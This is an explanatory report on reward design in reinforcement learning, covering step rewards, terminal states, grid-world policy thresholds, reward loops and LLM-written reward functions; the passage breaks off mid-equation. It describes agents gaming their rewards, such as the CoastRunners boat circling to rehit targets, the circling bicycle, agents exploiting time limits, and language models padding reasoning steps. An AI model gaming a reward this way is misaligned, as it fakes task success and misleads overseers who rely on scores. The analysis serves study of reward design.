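# Rewarding every state instead of only the goal: how agents come to linger, take risks or destroy themselves

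## Rewards, returns and how an episode ends

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards the behaviour that brings the largest total reward. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and AI companies use it to improve language models.

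A designer can reward only the finished task, or can assign a reward, positive or negative, to every state along the way. Rewards along the way often speed up learning, but they also count towards the total, so they can change which behaviour scores highest. An agent may get the highest total by never finishing, by taking a dangerous short cut to save time, or by destroying itself early to stop accumulating negative rewards. These outcomes follow from a few definitions and one convention about what happens after an episode ends.

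### A robot crossing a room

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. As an example, a room can be modelled as a row of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10, with a robot on square 0 and a door on square 10. The squares are the *states*, and the *actions* are to roll forward, roll back or stay put. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every state and action. In this room, rolling forward works nine times in ten, and otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it was. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot had a battery that could run flat, the state would have to include the battery's charge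 as well as the robot's square.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for what to do in each state, such as "always roll forward". An *episode* is one run of the task. It ends when the robot enters a *terminal state*, here the door, or when time runs out.

The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually weighted less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. One can also interpret γ as the chance that the episode continues at each step, which leaves a chance of 1 − γ that it breaks off. Because slips and other accidents make the return uncertain, the *optimal* policy is the one with the highest expected return.

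### Sparse and dense rewards

Suppose the robot gets +1 for reaching the door and 0 on every other step. This is a *sparse* reward. With γ = 0.9, a robot that arrives on the tenth step has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and one that arrives on the twentieth has about 0.14. Only the discount makes the faster robot's return higher, and without it both returns are exactly 1. Sutton and Barto pose this as a puzzle in which a maze robot, given +1 for escaping and no discounting, shows no improvement however long it trains. Every escape gives the same return, so the robot has no incentive to escape quickly.

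A *dense* reward arrives at every state or step. The designer might subtract 0.1 from the robot's reward at each step (a *step cost*), or give it more reward the closer it stands to the door. This report counts even a constant per-step reward as dense, because it arrives at every step and adds up. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes an agent that learns to turn a sample to a target orientation, instead calls a reward of −1 per step plus 100 at the target "sparse", because the −1 is the same whatever the agent does.

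The return includes rewards meant as hints as well as rewards for reaching the goal. If the designer gives the robot +0.2 for each step it spends near the door, intending only to guide it there, each 0.2 counts as much as 0.2 earned for arriving. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. They advise rewarding what one wants done and putting knowledge about how to do it elsewhere, for instance in the agent's starting policy. A recent robotics text, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), is more favorable to rewards for progress but also warns that "every reward term creates an incentive".

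Sometimes the dense reward matches the aim of the task. For a cart that has to keep a pole upright, Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, or −1 at each fall with discounting. Either way, the return is highest when the pole stays up longest. A *survival bonus* like this does no harm when the aim is to last as long as possible, which is not the aim in a task like crossing a room.

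### What an ending is worth

A terminal state is usually treated as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward at every step. Three steps at +1 followed by an ending give +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, so the return is 3 whether one adds up three terms or infinitely many. The value of a terminal state is therefore always zero, whether the ending is good or bad. If the room had an open stairwell, falling down it and leaving by the door would lead to the same terminal state in the mathematics, and only the reward on the last step would differ.

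Zero is neutral only when going on is also worth zero. Suppose each further step pays a constant r, and ending pays a single prize B. An agent that waits n steps and then ends the episode earns

r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿB, which equals r/(1 − γ) + γⁿ[B − r/(1 − γ)].

Only the second term depends on n, so the sign of the bracket determines when the agent should end the episode. If B is larger than r/(1 − γ), the agent should end it at once, but if B is smaller, every extra step increases the return and the agent should never end it. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) proves this for deterministic tasks in which every step gives the same reward.

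When the robot is on square 9, next to the door, with a hint of +0.2 per step and γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 0.2/(1 − γ) = 2. Going through the door is worth only 1, so the robot does best to stay. If the hint is reduced to 0.05, staying is worth 0.5, and the robot does better to leave.

When ending the episode earns no extra reward, the sign of r alone determines whether the agent should prolong the episode or end it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a task with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. The layout stays the same, but the agent should keep moving if every reward is +1 and leave immediately if every reward is −1.

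The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters when an episode can end. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to all rewards raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged. Sutton and Barto ask their readers to prove this and then to consider the same change in a maze, where the constant is added at every step and longer episodes collect more of it. If we subtract 1 from every reward for the undiscounted robot with its +1 at the door, it should hurry to the door, but if we add 1 instead, it should never leave the room.

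### Why designers reward the way as well as the goal

Designers accept this because a sparse reward can leave an agent with nothing to learn from. This is easiest to see in Q-learning, one of the simplest methods. The agent keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, the return that will follow. After each step it moves the entry for what it just did towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. If the table starts at zero and every reward so far is zero, each update leaves the table unchanged, so the agent wanders at random until it happens to reach the door. Even then, only the entry for the last move changes. Later visits gradually update the entries for earlier moves, working back towards the start.

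Language models have the same problem. A common training method samples a group of answers to one question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average and the model does not change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run on a task beyond the model's reach, in which the reward was 0.000 for 156 steps. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a video model that was rewarded only for success. It already solved 66.1% of mazes and improved to 72.9% in 1,000 training steps, but on a harder puzzle called FlowFree it went only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

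Partial credit can help a model start learning a task it never fully solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) took a family of programming puzzles that their model failed in all of 128 attempts. The model didn't learn from a pass-or-fail reward. Rewarding it for the fraction of test cases passed started the learning, but progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. When they then switched to the pass-or-fail reward, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps before rising abruptly to nearly all of them. Training with the dense reward had made full solutions likely enough for the model to learn from the sparse one.

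Even when an agent is scored at every step, all the rewards can be zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a path-finding task it never solved, and tried methods that score each step of an answer. One method completes the answer many times from each step and counts the successes. Since there were none, every step scored zero. Using a stronger model to produce the scores gave non-zero values, but the model being trained began repeating characters. Mixing in easier puzzles worked without changing the reward, provided they required the same kind of search.

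### Which dense rewards help

In an earlier study, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compared how quickly agents learn from different rewards that all lead to the same behaviour in the end. They began with a small textbook grid in which the agent heads for a goal, avoids lava and slips sideways one time in five. They drew roughly ten million reward functions at random, each giving every state its own value between −1 and +1. Only 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the intended route the best policy. Nobody designs rewards at random, but the figure gives some idea of how easily rewarding every state can make a different policy the best one.

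They then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of those 5,000 and counted how often the agent's top-rated action was the intended one. The counts differed widely. Learning tended to be fast when the agent could identify the right action without looking far ahead. They measured this by how far the discount factor could be lowered before the best policy changed. They also wanted a large *action gap*, the margin between the best action and the second best. Rewards from an optimisation program that balanced these two aims did slightly better than the grid's usual rewards, with 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps against 83,666. The program needs the intended policy as an input, so it is more useful for understanding what makes a reward good than for finding rewards for a task nobody has solved. *Tiered Reward* (2022), a later paper from the same group, offers a class of rewards that does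 not depend on the particular environment.

Further tests on a chain of 60 states produced three pieces of advice. One is to give a small penalty for each step, which works better than rewarding only the goal. Koenig and Simmons had argued as early as 1993 that, with a table of values starting at zero, learning time under a goal-only reward can grow exponentially with the number of states, while a step penalty keeps it polynomial. Their argument depends on the starting values: the penalty pushes the entry for every tried action below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent explores systematically. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, found much the same difference with a neural network in place of the table. Their agent drove an underpowered car out of a deepened valley. When the only reward was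 +1 at the goal, the main difficulty was finding the goal, and occasionally returning the car to its start helped. Resetting made little difference with a reward of −1 per step, because the agent already got feedback on every move.

Another piece of advice is to make subgoal rewards increase towards the goal. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal on every third state. Agents learned more slowly with equal subgoal rewards than with no subgoals, and much faster with increasing rewards than with equal ones.

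The last concerns rewards on every state, which help only when carefully designed. Their program's own dense reward kept all intermediate values negative, so that no state on the way could be more attractive than the goal. A second dense reward, with an action gap near zero, did much worse. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, had a similar problem when training tiny magnetic robots to steer through simulated blood vessels. A reward only at the end rarely trained them reliably. Penalising distance from the target at each step did not reliably fix this, and on a large open map it was slower than using no dense reward. A robot at distance 10 gets a penalty of 10 whether it has just come closer or drifted away. Basing the reward on the change in distance, a case of *potential-based shaping*, worked on every map size.

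Recent theory suggests that learning slows more when few outcomes earn a reward than when the reward comes late. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) solves a model in which an agent earns a substantial reward only if its series of moves ends close to a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the square of the distance by which the agent initially misses. By the paper's formula, an agent that initially misses by five effective target-widths takes several hundred times as long to learn as one that misses by three. Adding more moves before the reward barely changes the learning time; the agent first learns to hit the target and straightens its path afterwards. But the agent in this model fixes all its moves in advance, and Vastola and Rajan expect other factors to matter when earlier actions affect later states.

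In one such setting, delay does seem to slow learning. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) trained cooperating agents that had to get past laser beams to reach an exit. A reward for crossing a beam made learning much faster, but the benefit shrank as they delayed the reward by one to four steps, even though the share of rewarded moves stayed the same. They also built a maze in which that share went up while random explorers found the exit less often. The share rose only from 3 moves in 101 to 3 in 97, because unrewarded moves were removed, so the maze doesn't show a trend. It is still a counterexample to the idea that the share of rewarded moves measures how easy a task is to learn.

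## How the reward per step changes the best policy in a small grid world

The reward affects both how fast an agent learns and what it does once it has finished learning. The second effect is easiest to see in a world small enough to solve exactly, without any learning. The standard example, from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, is a grid with four columns and three rows.

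| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | | | | exit, +1 |
| **Row 2** | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| **Row 1** | start | | | |

A robot can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side, at right angles to that direction, with probability 0.1. If it hits the wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. The two exits are terminal states. Every other square gives the same reward r for each step the robot spends there. With no discounting, the return is the exit's reward plus r times the number of steps, so at r = −0.04 a robot that reaches the good exit after ten steps has a return of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

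The plan "up, up, right, right, right" would take the robot to the good exit if the robot never slipped. Because it sometimes slips, the plan ends there only 33% of the time, so the robot needs a policy that also covers the squares it reaches by accident. Below, (3,1) means column 3, row 1.

### The best policy in each published range

Russell and Norvig vary r while keeping the grid and the exits fixed. The table gives the best policy for the four ranges they publish and for their standard value of −0.04. It uses arrow notation, as *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) also does. The last two columns come from solving the equations for a robot at the start.

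| Reward per step r | Row 3 | Row 2 | Row 1 | Average steps | Chance of the −1 exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | any, any, ← | any, wall, ← | any, any, any, ↓ | never ends | 0 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | → → → | ↑ wall ← | ↑ ← ← ↓ | 7.7 | 0 |
| −0.04 | → → → | ↑ wall ↑ | ↑ ← ← ← | 6.7 | 1.4% |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | → → → | ↑ wall ↑ | ↑ → ↑ ← | 6.4 | 2.7% |
| below −1.6284 | → → → | ↑ wall → | → → → ↑ | 5.0 | 89% |

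When r is positive, the robot can collect an unlimited return by never leaving. Its choice of move matters only in the three squares next to an exit, where it must avoid any move that could accidentally take it out.

When r is slightly negative, the robot should still leave, but each extra step loses so little reward that it should take no risk at all. At (3,2), just left of the −1 exit, the best move is to push left into the wall. Four times in five the robot stays where it is, and otherwise it slips up or down, out of danger. Moving up would be faster, but one time in ten the robot would slip into the −1 exit.

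With a reward of −0.04 per step, that wait loses too much reward, and the robot at (3,2) moves up. It is still fairly cautious at (3,1), where it goes back around the wall instead of taking the short way to the good exit, which leads past the bad one. When the reward per step is between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the short way.

When the reward per step is below −1.6284, the penalty for each step is so large that the robot heads for the nearest exit, even though that exit is worth −1. From the starting square, it ends up at the −1 exit 89% of the time. The exits are still worth +1 and −1, so a designer who looked only at those values would have no reason to expect this behavior.

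### How many steps a risk is worth

For any fixed policy that is sure to end, the value of a square is

average exit reward + r × average number of steps.

Neither average depends on r, so a policy's value plotted against r is a straight line. AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7*, which asks students to find every threshold in this grid, gives this fact as a hint. At each r, the best policy is the one with the highest line, so the best policy changes where the top two lines cross.

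From (3,1), going back around the wall takes 8.42 steps on average and ends at the bad exit 2.6% of the time, for an average exit reward of 0.948. The short cut takes 4.13 steps and ends at the bad exit 12.2% of the time, for an average of 0.756. It saves 4.29 steps but lowers the average exit reward by 0.192, so it is better when the reward per step is below −0.192/4.29 = −0.0448. At the standard reward of −0.04, the longer route is only slightly better. Rounding that reward to −0.05 would make the robot take the short cut from (3,1), with nearly five times the risk of a bad exit.

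For a robot at the start, removing the last of the risk takes almost exactly one more step on average, 7.68 instead of 6.68. This eliminates a 1.37% chance of getting −1 instead of +1, which raises the expected final reward by 0.0137 × 2 = 0.0274.

### One threshold in full

A complete derivation is possible for the bottom-right corner, (4,1), which is directly below the −1 exit. Let V be the value of the corner and U the value of (3,1), the square to its left. When r is small, the robot has two sensible moves from the corner.

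It can push down against the edge. Then it stays put with probability 0.9 and slips left to safety with probability 0.1. It can never slip upwards, so it cannot fall into the exit. This gives

V = r + 0.9V + 0.1U, so V = U + 10r.

Alternatively, it can move left. This takes it to safety with probability 0.8, up into the bad exit with probability 0.1, and nowhere with probability 0.1:

V = r + 0.8U − 0.1 + 0.1V, so V = (r + 0.8U − 0.1)/0.9.

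The two moves are equally good when

0.9U + 9r = r + 0.8U − 0.1, which gives r = −(U + 1)/80.

U depends on r. At this level of r, a robot at (3,1) takes a route that can never lead it into the bad exit, and it reaches the good exit in 10.31 steps on average. So U = 1 + 10.31r, and substituting this gives 90.31r = −2, or r = −0.0221, where U is 0.77. This value of r is the published limit of the range in which the robot takes no risk.

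The robot takes an average of 10 steps to leave the corner by pushing against the edge, and 1.1 by moving left. But moving left has a one-in-nine chance of ending with −1 instead of 0.77. When r is above −0.0221, the 8.9 extra steps reduce the expected total reward by less than that risk does.

### The gaps between the ranges

The published ranges do not cover every negative r. Russell and Norvig mention six other optimal policies and leave them as an exercise. Solving the grid's equations shows that the best policy changes at eight negative values of r, each time in a single square.

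| As r falls below | Square | New best move |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0221 | (4,1) | left, past the −1 exit, instead of pushing against the edge |
| −0.0274 | (3,2) | up, instead of pushing against the wall |
| −0.0448 | (3,1) | up the short cut, instead of back around the wall |
| −0.0850 | (2,1) | right towards the short cut, instead of left |
| −0.4526 | (4,1) | up into the −1 exit, on purpose |
| −0.7311 | (1,1), the start | right, instead of up |
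| −1.5643 | (3,1) | right towards the corner and the −1 exit |
| −1.6497 | (3,2) | right into the −1 exit |

Two of these limits differ slightly from the printed ones. The switch at −0.4526 was printed as −0.4278, and the one at −1.6497 as −1.6284. The first can be checked in the corner, where moving up enters the bad exit with probability 0.8 and reaches (3,1) with probability 0.1, while moving left enters the exit with probability 0.1 and reaches (3,1) with probability 0.8. So the robot should enter the exit on purpose when (3,1) is worth less than the exit's −1. With the short cut in use, (3,1) is worth 0.729 + 3.82r, which falls to −1 at r = −0.4526. At r = −0.43, just past the printed limit, it is still worth about −0.91. The lecture slides *Sequential decision problems and MDPs* also give −0.0480 as the lower limit for the −0.04 policy, but the comparison at (3,1) gives −0.0448.

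The last switch also affects the best policy in the bottom range. For r below −1.6284, Gao has the robot at (3,2) head for the good exit, reasoning that this is better on average although the bad exit is closer. That holds only down to −1.6497. From (3,2), heading for the good exit takes 2.33 steps on average and gives an average exit reward of 0.75, while heading for the bad one takes 1.38 steps and gives −0.82. Heading for the bad exit therefore saves 0.95 of a step but lowers the exit reward by 1.57, which makes it the better choice when r is below about −1.65.

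The thresholds are the same whether the example attaches rewards to squares or to moves. In Russell and Norvig's third edition, the robot receives r for being in a square. Hahsler's programming notebook *MDP* uses a newer version of the textbook's figure, which gives −0.04 for an ordinary move and only +1 or −1 for the move into an exit. An episode with ten ordinary squares then has nine ordinary moves before the move into the exit, so the robot receives the −0.04 one time fewer and every return rises by 0.04. The start is worth 0.745 in Hahsler's calculation and 0.705 in the textbook's, and the best policy is the same. For any negative r, the change adds −r to the value of every policy that is sure to end, so it cannot move a threshold.

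### Adding a constant to every reward

Changing r in the grid is a case of something more general. Suppose an episode brings T rewards, and the designer adds a constant c to each of them. The return G becomes

G + c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or simply G + cT without discounting. If every episode has the same length whatever the agent does, the added term is the same for every policy, so the order of the policies does not change, just as in a task that never ends.

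If the agent's behaviour affects T, the added term differs between policies, and raising the constant never makes the best policy shorter. To prove this, write G(π) for a policy's expected return before the change and L(π) for its expected length, with later steps discounted like the rewards. Let π be the best policy with constant c, and π′ the best with a larger constant c′. Since each is best in its own case,

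G(π) + cL(π) ≥ G(π′) + cL(π′),

G(π′) + c′L(π′) ≥ G(π) + c′L(π).

Adding the two lines and cancelling G leaves

(c′ − c)(L(π′) − L(π)) ≥ 0.

Since c′ is larger than c, L(π′) must be at least as large as L(π). The proof assumes only that both policies have finite returns, so it isn't specific to grids or robots. This result explains why the average number of steps in the first table never rises as r falls.

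In the grid with r = −0.04, subtracting 0.05 from every reward gives a step reward of −0.09 and exits worth 0.95 and −1.05, and the best policy becomes taking the short cut. Adding 0.05 makes the step reward +0.01, and without discounting the robot should never leave. Both changes leave the gap between the exits at 2. Shifting both exit rewards equally doesn't affect how policies that are sure to end compare with each other, because each episode collects exactly one exit reward. For every negative r, exits worth +11 and +9 would give the same best policies as +1 and −1.

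Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, since it multiplies every return equally. A step penalty of 4 with exits at +100 and −100 gives the same best policy as a step penalty of 0.04 with exits at +1 and −1. Whether a step penalty is large or small therefore depends on the gap between the exit rewards. If a designer tunes the penalty and later rescales only the exit rewards, this can change how much risk the robot takes.

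A time limit does not remove the effect, because the agent can still end an episode before the limit. The limit can also make the best move depend on how many steps are left. In Russell and Norvig's example, a robot at (3,1) with three steps left must take the short cut to have any chance of reaching the good exit, but with a hundred steps left it has time for the safe route.

Discounting raises the reward per step above which the robot should stay forever. The published threshold of exactly zero applies to the undiscounted grid. With γ = 0.99 and an exit reward of +1, the formula in the previous section gives a threshold of r = 0.01, so the robot should leave if r is below that and stay if it is above.

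The effect disappears if the agent keeps receiving the constant after the episode ends. Adding c to the reward for every step and c/(1 − γ) to the value of every terminal state in effect makes all episodes infinitely long, so the ranking of the policies does not change.

### When only one square has a different reward

*Exercise 17.10*, from the same textbook, varies the reward r of a single square instead of all ordinary squares. The task is to find the best policy for r = −100, −3, 0 and +3 on a 3×3 grid with the same slips and a discount factor of 0.99. Busa (2017) gives the layout of the rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*. The top-right square is a terminal state worth +10. The top-left square, two moves from the exit, gives r, and the rest give −1 per step.

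At r = −100, the effect is clearest in the square just below the special one. The direct way to the exit starts with a move to the right, but that move slips up into the special square one time in ten. The best policy is therefore to move down, away from both the special square and the exit, and go the long way round. At r = −3, the best policy is to move right, because the occasional −3 lowers the expected reward less than the detour would. Solving the equations shows that the best move changes at about r = −21.

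At r = 0, the special square is the only one without a penalty. A robot just below it now moves up into it and then along the top row to the exit, a route as short as the other direct ones. The robot does not stay in the special square, because waiting there earns nothing and discounting makes a later +10 worth less.

At r = +3 the robot should never finish. If it could stay in the special square forever, it would collect 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. Slips reduce that somewhat, but it is still far more than the 10 for leaving. In the middle of the top row, the best move is left, even though the exit is just to the right. In the square just below the exit, the best move is down, because a robot moving left might slip and end up in the exit.

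A much smaller reward would be enough to make the robot linger. From about r = 0.06, a robot in the special square does best to push against the upper edge and collect r until a slip carries it out. At about r = 0.25, one fortieth of the reward for finishing, the special square becomes worth 10, as much as the exit. Above that, a robot in the middle of the top row does best to turn back.

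## Lingering: when collecting rewards on the way pays more than finishing

An agent is *lingering* when it could finish the task but gets more reward by not finishing, as when a robot turns back from an exit worth +10 to collect +3 per step. Two kinds of reward cause this. The first comes on every step until the episode ends, so finishing stops it. The second comes with progress but has no matching penalty for retreat, so the agent can back up and collect reward for the same progress repeatedly.

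### When every step pays

Suppose an agent stands next to a goal worth G and earns r for each step it waits. By the earlier formula for when to end an episode, it should wait forever if r is above (1 − γ)G. For G = 1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is only 0.01, and raising γ to 0.999 lowers it to 0.001. Designers choose a high γ so that distant rewards still count, but a high γ also lets a smaller bonus keep the agent from finishing.

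The threshold falls further if the agent has to give up the bonus while it walks to the goal. A goal reward that comes after k unpaid steps is worth γᵏG now, so staying is better when r > (1 − γ)γᵏG. For γ = 0.99 and a goal 100 steps away, the threshold is about 0.0037G.

Survival bonuses can make robots linger. They teach a robot not to fall, but a robot can also collect them by standing still, and it risks falling if it tries something harder. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to kick a ball, therefore gives the robot only a tenth of the survival bonus until it has touched the ball, and the full bonus after that. A language model that earns a reward for each step of its reasoning has a similar incentive to add steps.

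### When progress pays and retreat is free

Take two squares, A and B, with a door next to B that is worth G. The designer pays the robot p for each move from A to B, because that move brings it closer to the door. Moving back from B to A costs nothing. A robot on B can leave through the door, or it can go back to A and return. If it shuttles forever, its rewards are 0, p, 0, p and so on, and its return is

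γp + γ³p + γ⁵p + … = γp(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = γp/(1 − γ²).

With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 0.099/0.0199, or about 4.97, while the door is worth 1. Shuttling is better than leaving whenever p is above (1 − γ²)G/γ, which is about 0.020 here. That is roughly twice the threshold for a bonus on every step, because the shuttling robot receives the bonus only on every other step.

The same sum works for any *reward loop*, a cycle of states with a net gain on each lap. If one lap takes k steps and its discounted rewards add up to g, repeating it forever is worth g/(1 − γᵏ). Without discounting, repeating a loop with any positive g gives an unlimited return.

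Adding a penalty of p for moving from B to A removes the incentive to circle. The total reward for a lap starting at B is then −p + γp, which is slightly negative with discounting and zero without it. Potential-based shaping generalizes this fix.

An agent that earns the same bonus everywhere can linger by standing still, but an agent in a reward loop has to keep moving to collect its rewards, so it can look busy.

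### The bicycle, the soccer player and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the way back.

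If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, a lap with a radius of 50 metres earned credit for 100 metres of progress, so ten laps earned as much as riding all the way to the goal. But riding straight would have earned credit about three times as fast, since a lap of radius R is 2πR long and earns credit for only 2R. So circling near the start was probably not the best policy even for this reward. Circling may just have been easy to find, because circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle.

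Klassen gives a simplified version and a fix. The bicycle moves along a row of four squares. Each move gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last square to the goal gives 100. Adding 3 for each move towards the goal makes a forward move worth +2, while a backward move is still worth −1, so each trip there and back gains 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can collect more than 100 by going back and forth for long enough. If 3 is also subtracted for each backward move, the round trip loses 2, as it did with the original rewards.

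*Reinforcement Learning* gives a hypothetical example of a soccer agent rewarded for making contact with the ball. The agent might touch the ball, break contact and touch it again instead of trying to win. This is the same loop as the shuttle between A and B, with "not touching" and "touching" as the two squares. The fix in the overview comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, the subject of Klassen's slides. With γ = 0.99, it could add 0.99 to the reward for gaining contact and subtract 1 for losing it. Breaking contact and regaining it would then change the return by −1 + 0.99 × 0.99, a loss of about 0.02.

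Nobody had added a hint to the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game gives no points for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by finishing the course normally.

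OpenAI had put the game into a benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. An engineer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

The boat can keep earning reward by looping because the targets reappear, so rewarding each target only once would remove the incentive to loop. OpenAI proposed broader remedies: imitating human players, having people rate the agent's episodes, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It did not report testing any of them on the boat. It also warned that a reward inferred from other games could be wrong. For example, an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road hardly matters in a setting with higher stakes.

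### Reward functions written by a language model

Reward functions written by language models can have the same flaw. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description and had it write a reward function as a short program. They then trained an agent on that reward with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Nine of their tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the squares near it. They trained each MiniGrid agent for 3,000 episodes and repeated each main experiment with ten random seeds. In the DoorKey-8×8 task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

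One of the generated functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. The delay condition explains this behavior well. The experiment used γ = 0.99, and reaching a MiniGrid goal gives a reward of at most 1, so the threshold is about 0.01 per step. Turns gave no reward, but a circle with two forward steps for each turn still averages 0.013 per step.

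Another function for the same task paid 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Collected forever, that 0.01 is worth about as much as the goal. In a trial run of 500 episodes, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. Wang and colleagues sent the results and a diagnosis back to the language model, which made three revisions:

- It replaced the bonus for holding the key with a bonus for getting further to the right than before. The agent could collect this only once per column, so it could not form a loop. Success in the next trial run was 67%.
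- It raised the rewards for the key and the door and added more bonuses for exploring. Success was 78%.
- It removed the continuing bonuses for exploring and added a penalty after 60 steps without movement. After full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

The table gives success rates for three of the tasks, averaged over the ten seeds. In KeyCorridor the agent must find its way through corridors, and in LavaGap it must get past lava.

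| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

On LavaGap, where agents often succeeded without the added rewards, the rewards made them do worse. On DoorKey-8×8, results for first attempts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of the generated functions with five seeds each. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, though the uncertainty is large with so few functions.

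The reward functions had other faults besides reward flooding. For instance, some confused the codes for the agent's actions, and a few gave bonuses too small to help. Wang and colleagues did not count how often each fault occurred, so their averages don't show how much of the damage came from lingering.

The check for flooding raises a warning when the average reward in a trial run is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. Several comparisons suggest that general advice accounted for much of the improvement. On DoorKey-8×8, agents reached 68.6% success when the language model got only the numbers and a request to improve its reward function. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, including "Do NOT add per-step bonuses", raised this to 87.6%. Adding the specific warnings raised it to 97.6%, but ten seeds are too few to distinguish that from the result with the list alone.

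Giving the advice at the start also helped. When the models received a full description of the task's interface and a recommendation to use one-time rewards, Haiku's first attempts reached 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's reached 99.5%. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the further gains from revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

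The check also gives false alarms. In a small test with three seeds, agents on KeyCorridor succeeded 100% of the time without the check and 71% with it. The check failed completely on two tasks in which a simulated robot has to run or hop forward. Those tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero and every good run triggered the warning. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

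One-time rewards prevent the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but Wang and colleagues point out that the rewards can still change which route it prefers. A large enough reward for picking up a key can lead the agent to take a detour for a key it doesn't need.

### What a time limit changes

With a time limit of T steps, an agent can earn at most r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) by waiting. If r is 0.02 per step and γ is 0.99, waiting until the limit earns less than a goal worth 1 when the limit is 68 steps or fewer.

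But an agent that knows how much time is left can do both. As long as r is above (1 − γ)G, each extra step of waiting increases its return, so the agent should collect the bonus until the last moment and then finish. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows a related effect in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When the robot could observe the remaining time, it learned to leap forward just before the 300-step limit, because the episode would end before a bad landing could reduce its reward.

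Time limits can also mislead the learning algorithm. Many algorithms, including Q-learning, base each estimate partly on the estimated value of the next state, a method called *bootstrapping*. At a true ending, that value is zero. A common mistake is to use zero at a timeout as well, even when the limit exists only to restart training. If a robot is walking well when time runs out, the algorithm then treats it as if it had fallen over.

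The error can be large. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, so that walking forever is worth 100. Every state looks the same to it, and training stops each episode after 100 steps. One update in a hundred then wrongly counts the future as zero, and the estimate V settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V,

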